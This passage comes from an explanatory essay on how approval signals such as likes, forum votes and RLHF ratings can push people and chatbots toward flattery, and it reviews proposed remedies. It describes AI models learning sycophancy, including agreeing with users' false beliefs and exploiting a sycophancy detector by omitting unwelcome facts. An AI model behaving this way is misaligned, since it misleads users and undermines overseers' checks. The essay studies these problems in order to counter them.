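They consider ordinary RLHF closest to using final tastes, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore get a high rating by changing the rater's mind, whether through good reasons or flattery.

Regularly collecting new ratings lets people say when their tastes have changed, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this may not help after lock-in. The converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories, and by round 14 the chatbot's users would sincerely prefer pleasing answers.

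Influence can be good, as when people use a tutor or a therapy chatbot because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues argue that people often cannot distinguish welcome influence from manipulation from the mathematics alone, because the same numbers can describe either. Their deliberately simple examples don't show how often real systems change people's tastes, but they do show that measuring ρ would not be enough to determine whether a change was an improvement.

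### Likes that already train models

Approval on social media already helps train language models, because developers use votes on posts as preference labels. If Nora's joke, which got thirty likes, were a Reddit comment, a developer could pair it with a comment under the same post that got ten votes and train a reward model to score the joke higher.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes a first stage of training for preference models that used pairs of Reddit comments, with the more upvoted one labelled as better. The researchers also scored each answer from the question site Stack Exchange as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, and added a point if the asker had accepted it. An unaccepted answer with 10 upvotes scored 3, and one with 30 scored 5.

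An early Reddit comment has more time to collect votes than a late one. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset corrects for this by counting a comment as preferred only if it was posted later and scored higher. It contains 385,000 such comparisons from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Researchers still use it, for example in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

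The largest of these projects is Alibaba's *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which compared votes from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. It used 800,000 pairs of answers from each site and labelled the answer with more net votes as better. Stack Exchange votes were the most useful. A reward model trained on them averaged 84.4 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 77.0 per cent for Reddit votes. The researchers then trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. Using the result in Alibaba's own RLHF raised scores on internal tests by 4 to 8 per cent.

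Forum votes may influence what people post, and they can also influence what a model writes if it is trained on them. If forum users upvote agreement or confident jokes, a reward model can learn to favor them too, although no user of the chatbot rated an answer that way. The difference between Stack Exchange and Reddit suggests that the choice of forum matters. Wang and colleagues did not test for sycophancy, so their results don't show whether forum votes lead to more or less of it than other ratings do.

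These datasets do not close the loop by themselves, because people wrote the comments and voted on them. The Stanford dataset also dates from 2022, so its votes cannot reflect any taste that people have since acquired from chatbots, which makes old votes somewhat like reference data. Newer votes could close the loop if people post chatbot text, imitate chatbots' style or vote with tastes that chatbots have changed. A developer who collected the same forum's votes every year would then pick up those changes without collecting ratings from its own users.

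### Testing the loop

Researchers have measured parts of the loop, but not the part that distinguishes it from ordinary training on fixed preferences.

| Assumption | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|
| Users pick some styles more reliably than others | Yes. Raters in two large datasets preferred the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time, excluding ties |
| Tastes move toward a model's average output | Not for flattery. In the closest study, people's ratings of a friendly model fell with use |
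| The new model matches users' picks exactly | Yes, and it is false. GPT-2 did not match even its reference data |
| The people whose tastes changed supply the next ratings | Partly. OpenAI and Meta have trained on users' reactions, but have not published how many of the same people rated successive versions |
| All users share one set of tastes | No. Wei and colleagues describe a version with several groups but have not analysed it |
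| Picks make up most of the training data | Not for the leading chatbots, whose developers don't publish the proportions |

The second assumption could be wrong in direction as well as size. Suppose users in the two-style example tired of whichever style they saw most, so their tastes moved away from the average output at the same rate. The share of pleasing answers would then fall from 60 per cent to below 50, swing back, and eventually settle at 50. The same loop can lead to lock-in or balance, depending on whether familiarity makes people like a style more or less.

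The clearest test would use two groups of users with similar tastes. Researchers would give one group a chatbot that is pleasing 60 per cent of the time and the other a chatbot that is candid 60 per cent of the time, then retrain each chatbot on its own group's choices for several rounds. If users' tastes follow their chatbot's style closely enough, the two chatbots should grow further apart. If tastes stay fixed, both chatbots should move toward whichever style users preferred at the start.

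The speed of the change would be a second test. If tastes are fixed, there is no reference data and there are many candidates, the log-odds of a pleasing answer should rise by the same amount in every round. In the coupled example, they rise by 0, 0.04, 0.08 and then 0.11. Growing increases would suggest that users' tastes were changing, although a reward model whose errors grew could also produce them.

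The researchers could separate those two explanations by replacing the raters halfway through with people who had never used either chatbot. If changed tastes were driving the chatbots apart, the new raters' picks should slow or reverse the divergence. If the divergence continued at the same speed, the cause would more likely be in the models or the training. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with different amounts of reference data. With enough of it, both chatbots should end up with the same mix of answers, whichever style led at the start.

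## What could weaken the drift?

Platforms and developers could weaken approval drift by changing what earns approval, how training uses it, or who gives it and when. The best-tested remedy is a pair of reaction buttons, which researchers have tried only on a simulated platform. It is harder to tell how much OpenAI's changes have helped since it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

### Buttons for trust

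A like rewards Nora for pleasing her readers, whether or not her post is true. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* (Globig, Holtz and Sharot, 2023) tested whether "trust" and "distrust" buttons would give people a reason to share accurate news.

First, 106 people saw 100 news posts, half of them true, from a fact-checking website, and could react with like, dislike, trust and distrust buttons. They liked true posts 6 percentage points more often than false ones, and trusted them 10 points more often. The negative buttons differed more, as people distrusted false posts 16 points more often than true ones but disliked them only 3 points more often.

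In two later experiments, new participants chose which posts to share. After each share, they saw how many people had reacted to it. They believed the reactions were live, but the researchers had taken them from the first experiment. In one experiment, with 288 people, each person saw a single kind of reaction. In the other, with 391 people, each person saw either likes and dislikes or trusts and distrusts. Both experiments also had a group that saw no reactions. The table shows how much more often people shared true posts than false ones.

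| Reactions shown | One kind at a time | Positive and negative together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Likes or dislikes | 8.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Trusts or distrusts | 18.0 points | 10.1 points |

The researchers repeated the experiments with new participants and got similar results. The trust and distrust buttons didn't make people share less. People shared 36 per cent of posts when they saw both trusts and distrusts, compared with 30 per cent when they saw both likes and dislikes. In three of four experiments, people who saw trusts or distrusts were also slightly better at judging the posts' accuracy afterwards.

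Sharing was not significantly less accurate with likes and dislikes than with no reactions. So these experiments are evidence that trust buttons help, but not that likes spread misinformation.

The buttons may work through reinforcement, or the word "trust" may remind people to think about accuracy. Globig and colleagues fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. People who saw trusts and distrusts gave more weight to evidence for the accurate choice, but they didn't wait for more of it. Either explanation could produce this result. Showing people random numbers of trusts would help tell the two apart, because only the reminder should still work.

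A trust button records what readers believe, so it will reward a falsehood in a community that believes it. Democrats' use of the trust and distrust buttons tracked accuracy more closely than Republicans' did. On a real platform, people might start to press "trust" to support their own side. The buttons would do little about Nora's jokes, which are neither true nor false, but they could help with her café reviews. If pleasing reviews got 5 more likes than candid ones, candid reviews got 5 more trusts, and she valued likes and trusts equally, the differences would cancel out and her share of pleasing reviews would stay at 30 per cent instead of rising to 54.

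### Hiding likes

Instagram began a trial in Canada in 2019 that hid the total number of likes on posts, and later extended it to countries including Australia and Japan. According to *Are Instagram Likes Disappearing*, a blog post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Instagram wanted people to post more authentic content instead of whatever would get the most likes. But people could still open a list of everyone who had liked their own posts, so the trial hid likes mainly from other people and left the poster's reward in place. That made it a poor test of reinforcement, though it could have weakened norm learning, since Nora would no longer see how popular other people's jokes were.

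Instagram's trial of hiding like counts had no particular effect on wellbeing, according to the critic Ben Grosser in *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*. He objects that the trial was likely to find little because Instagram left every other number on the screen. Instagram later made hiding the counts optional, and less than 3 per cent of creators were doing so by August 2021, according to *Less than 3% of Instagram Creators Are Hiding Public Like Counts*, by the marketing company CreatorIQ. Wallace and Buil also studied feelings in *Hiding Instagram Likes*, which used imagined scenarios to examine loneliness and negative mood in 280 users. A null result on wellbeing doesn't settle whether people post differently when counts are hidden.

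In June 2024, X (formerly Twitter) hid who had liked a post from third parties, though the post's author could still see. People might have felt freer to like posts they would not want to be seen liking, such as partisan ones, which would have changed what authors were rewarded for. *When “Likers” Go Private* (2026) compared 154,122 posts by 1,068 accounts from before and after the change and found no detectable increase in likes for such posts.

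A better test of reinforcement would hide likes from the people who receive them. If likes sustain Nora's joking, she should slowly return to photographs, though habit could delay this for months. She would also lose useful information, such as which captions her readers find clear. Platforms could instead add dislike counts, which made posters more moderate in simulations.

### A penalty for agreement

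Developers have more control over a model's reward than platforms have over Nora's. Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for questions that reveal a false belief. Among the policies that agree with the belief no more often than the starting policy did, they choose the one closest in Kullback-Leibler divergence to π\*, the best policy under ordinary training.

They prove that a developer can get this policy by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of every agreeing answer. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−βλ). If m₁ and m₀ are again the average weights of agreeing answers and corrections, agreement stays at its starting level when

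m₁ × e^(−βλ) = m₀.

Solving for the penalty gives

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀).

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training doesn't increase agreement and the penalty is zero. In the earlier example, m₁ was 2.72, m₀ was 1 and β was 2, so λ is 0.5. With that penalty, the model still agrees 30 per cent of the time after training, instead of 54 per cent.

This is the closest policy because its divergence from π\* is the sum of two terms, neither of which can be negative, and it makes both as small as the limit allows. The first term depends on how often the policy agrees. It grows as the share of agreement moves away from 54 per cent, so it is smallest at the closest permitted share, 30 per cent. The second depends on how the policy divides probability among answers of the same kind, and it is zero if those answers keep the relative probabilities they have under π\*. Subtracting the same amount from the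 reward for every agreeing answer meets both conditions, because it lowers the probabilities of those answers in proportion. The model therefore keeps what else it learned from the ratings, such as how to explain a correction clearly.

The penalty limits how often a model agrees, but not how persuasively. In the earlier example, one agreeing answer in a hundred was unusually charming, and training at a β of 2 raised agreement from 30 to 93 per cent. A penalty of about 1.7 would bring agreement back to 30 per cent, but nearly all the agreeing answers would still be unusually charming. The penalty also doesn't remove sycophancy that the model had before preference training, which was most of the sycophancy in several open models. A larger penalty could reduce that too, but the resulting model would be further from π\*.

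Calculating a separate penalty for every question would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty that keeps agreement constant on average. Suppose a model starts by agreeing 30 per cent of the time on each of two questions. Agreement scores 0.5 higher than correction on the first question and the same as correction on the second. With a β of 2, a penalty of about 0.28 keeps the average at 30 per cent, but agreement rises to 40 per cent on the first question and falls to 20 per cent on the second.

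A more serious difficulty is knowing which users are wrong. The measure of agreement doesn't account for accuracy, so the developer has to apply the penalty only where the user's belief is false. Suppose a user is right, the model starts by agreeing 90 per cent of the time, and agreement and correction score the same. A penalty of 0.5 would cut agreement to 77 per cent, so the model would wrongly contradict 23 such users in 100 instead of 10. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that much of the agreement people reward is with users who are right, so penalising all agreement would discard a lot of useful training. Developers can use well-known misconceptions in training, but it is harder to use cases like Omar's budget, where nobody has checked whether the user is right.

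The developer also needs a way to detect agreement, such as an AI judge or a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A model trained against a detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. For example, it could praise Omar's ambition and leave out the budget, and a detector might count that response as neutral.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty on a language model. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and then using best-of-N selection. This is good evidence that such penalties can reduce agreement. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much more usefulness the smallest penalty would preserve than a cruder one.

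### Asking later or asking someone else

A thumbs-up usually records how Omar feels just after he reads an answer. If he rated it again a year later, he would know whether the budget had held. Skinner could not have trained a dog with a delay that long, but a developer can store the answer and match it with the later rating.

An invented example shows how collecting ratings later could reverse the result. Suppose 40 out of 100 business plans have a serious flaw. Immediately after reading, 80 per cent of users approve of a flattering answer and 60 per cent approve of a candid one. A year later, people with sound plans give the same ratings. Among people with flawed plans, 20 per cent now approve of the flattering answer and 90 per cent approve of the candid one. Overall approval is then 56 per cent for flattery and 72 per cent for candour.

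Outcome ratings work only if people whose plans failed give them too, and those whose businesses failed may have closed their accounts. If only one in ten of the people whose plans failed responds to the later survey, flattery again scores higher, by 76 to 62 per cent. Luck also affects outcomes, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the ratings arrive. Outcome ratings would therefore work better for questions with quick, checkable results, such as whether a repair worked, than for career advice.

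OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term user satisfaction counts heavily. Kirk and colleagues found that ratings of friendly models fell with use, which is an indirect reason to expect this change to help. But whether it helps depends largely on how a company measures satisfaction, since counting return visits could reward attachment instead.

Developers could also ask someone other than the user to judge the answers. An independent expert is less likely to share Omar's mistake, but experts are expensive and can judge only a small fraction of answers. They would also have to read people's private conversations, unless developers wrote test cases instead. And they need time and sources, since the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study struggled to recognise good corrections of difficult misconceptions.

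### What OpenAI changed

Before the GPT-4o update, the safety tests that could stop an OpenAI release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In May 2025, OpenAI said it would also treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to acting on testers' judgement about these problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on checks by its staff, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before its release.

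These changes address the decision to release the update, when users' approval outweighed the testers' unease. But they rely on testers noticing the right problem, and in April the testers were more concerned about tone. OpenAI also planned to change its training and standing instructions to discourage sycophancy, and to let users choose among several personalities. A choice of personalities gives users more control, but someone who enjoys flattery can pick the one that flatters them most.

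OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values as the basis of the new version, including honesty and support for people's ability to make their own choices. Models should approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but a model should not adopt one merely because the user seems to want to hear it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

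*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. But it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. With Omar, that would mean pointing out the gap in the budget and then helping with whichever plan he chose.

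Writing this down does not ensure that models do it. OpenAI's earlier Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new version. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them poor guides to difficult cases. The new version lets models adapt their style to what people prefer, so a model could keep the warmth that wins approval as long as the substance of its answers does not change.

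OpenAI tested how well its models follow the Spec as a whole, using 596 short conversations that covered all the Spec's sections on text (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, so it may have come first partly because it favours its own judgements. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading criteria against human labels, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

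These scores are weak evidence about sycophancy. Guo and Wolfe gave no separate figure for it, and some of the improvement reflects changes to the Spec after OpenAI had trained the older models. The test also used simple, everyday requests, without the repeated pressure that produced most of the failures in *FIGS*. The instruction to put accuracy first made failures much rarer in that study and is easy to add. It would be worth testing in ordinary use, partly to see whether it makes models contradict people who are right.

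### If users' tastes change

Some of these remedies depend on users continuing to value what they value now. Others would still work if people came to prefer flattery.

| Remedy | Would it work if users came to prefer flattery? |
|---|---|
| Trust and distrust buttons | Yes, if people could still tell true posts from false ones and chose to mark the difference |
| Hiding likes from the people who receive them | Yes, because a change in readers' tastes would not reach the poster through likes |
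| An agreement penalty set once | Only partly, because the advantage of agreement could outgrow it |
| An agreement penalty recalculated for each release | Yes, where the developer can identify false beliefs |
| Long-term satisfaction | Not reliably, because later ratings would reflect the new taste |
| Ratings based on measured outcomes | Yes, if the measure is a fact, such as whether the money ran out |
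| Expert checks | Yes, unless the experts' tastes changed too |
| Reference data | Yes, if it was collected before the change and makes up enough of the training data |

A fixed agreement penalty and a recalculated one can have very different results. If users' growing taste for flattery doubled the advantage of agreeing answers from 0.5 to 1, a penalty fixed at 0.5 would let agreement rise from 30 to 54 per cent at a β of 2. The original advantage would have caused the same rise without a penalty. A recalculated penalty would increase to 1 and keep agreement at 30 per cent.

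Even a recalculated penalty would not stop tastes from changing. In the two-style example of the coupled loop, a penalty could hold pleasing answers at 60 per cent of the chatbot's output. Users would still see more of them than of candid ones, and would gradually come to like them more, eventually by 0.2 points. If the developer then dropped the penalty, the share of pleasing answers would rise to 65 per cent in a single round. Users with that taste might also move to a competitor that had never used a penalty, so a developer could lose users by keeping one.
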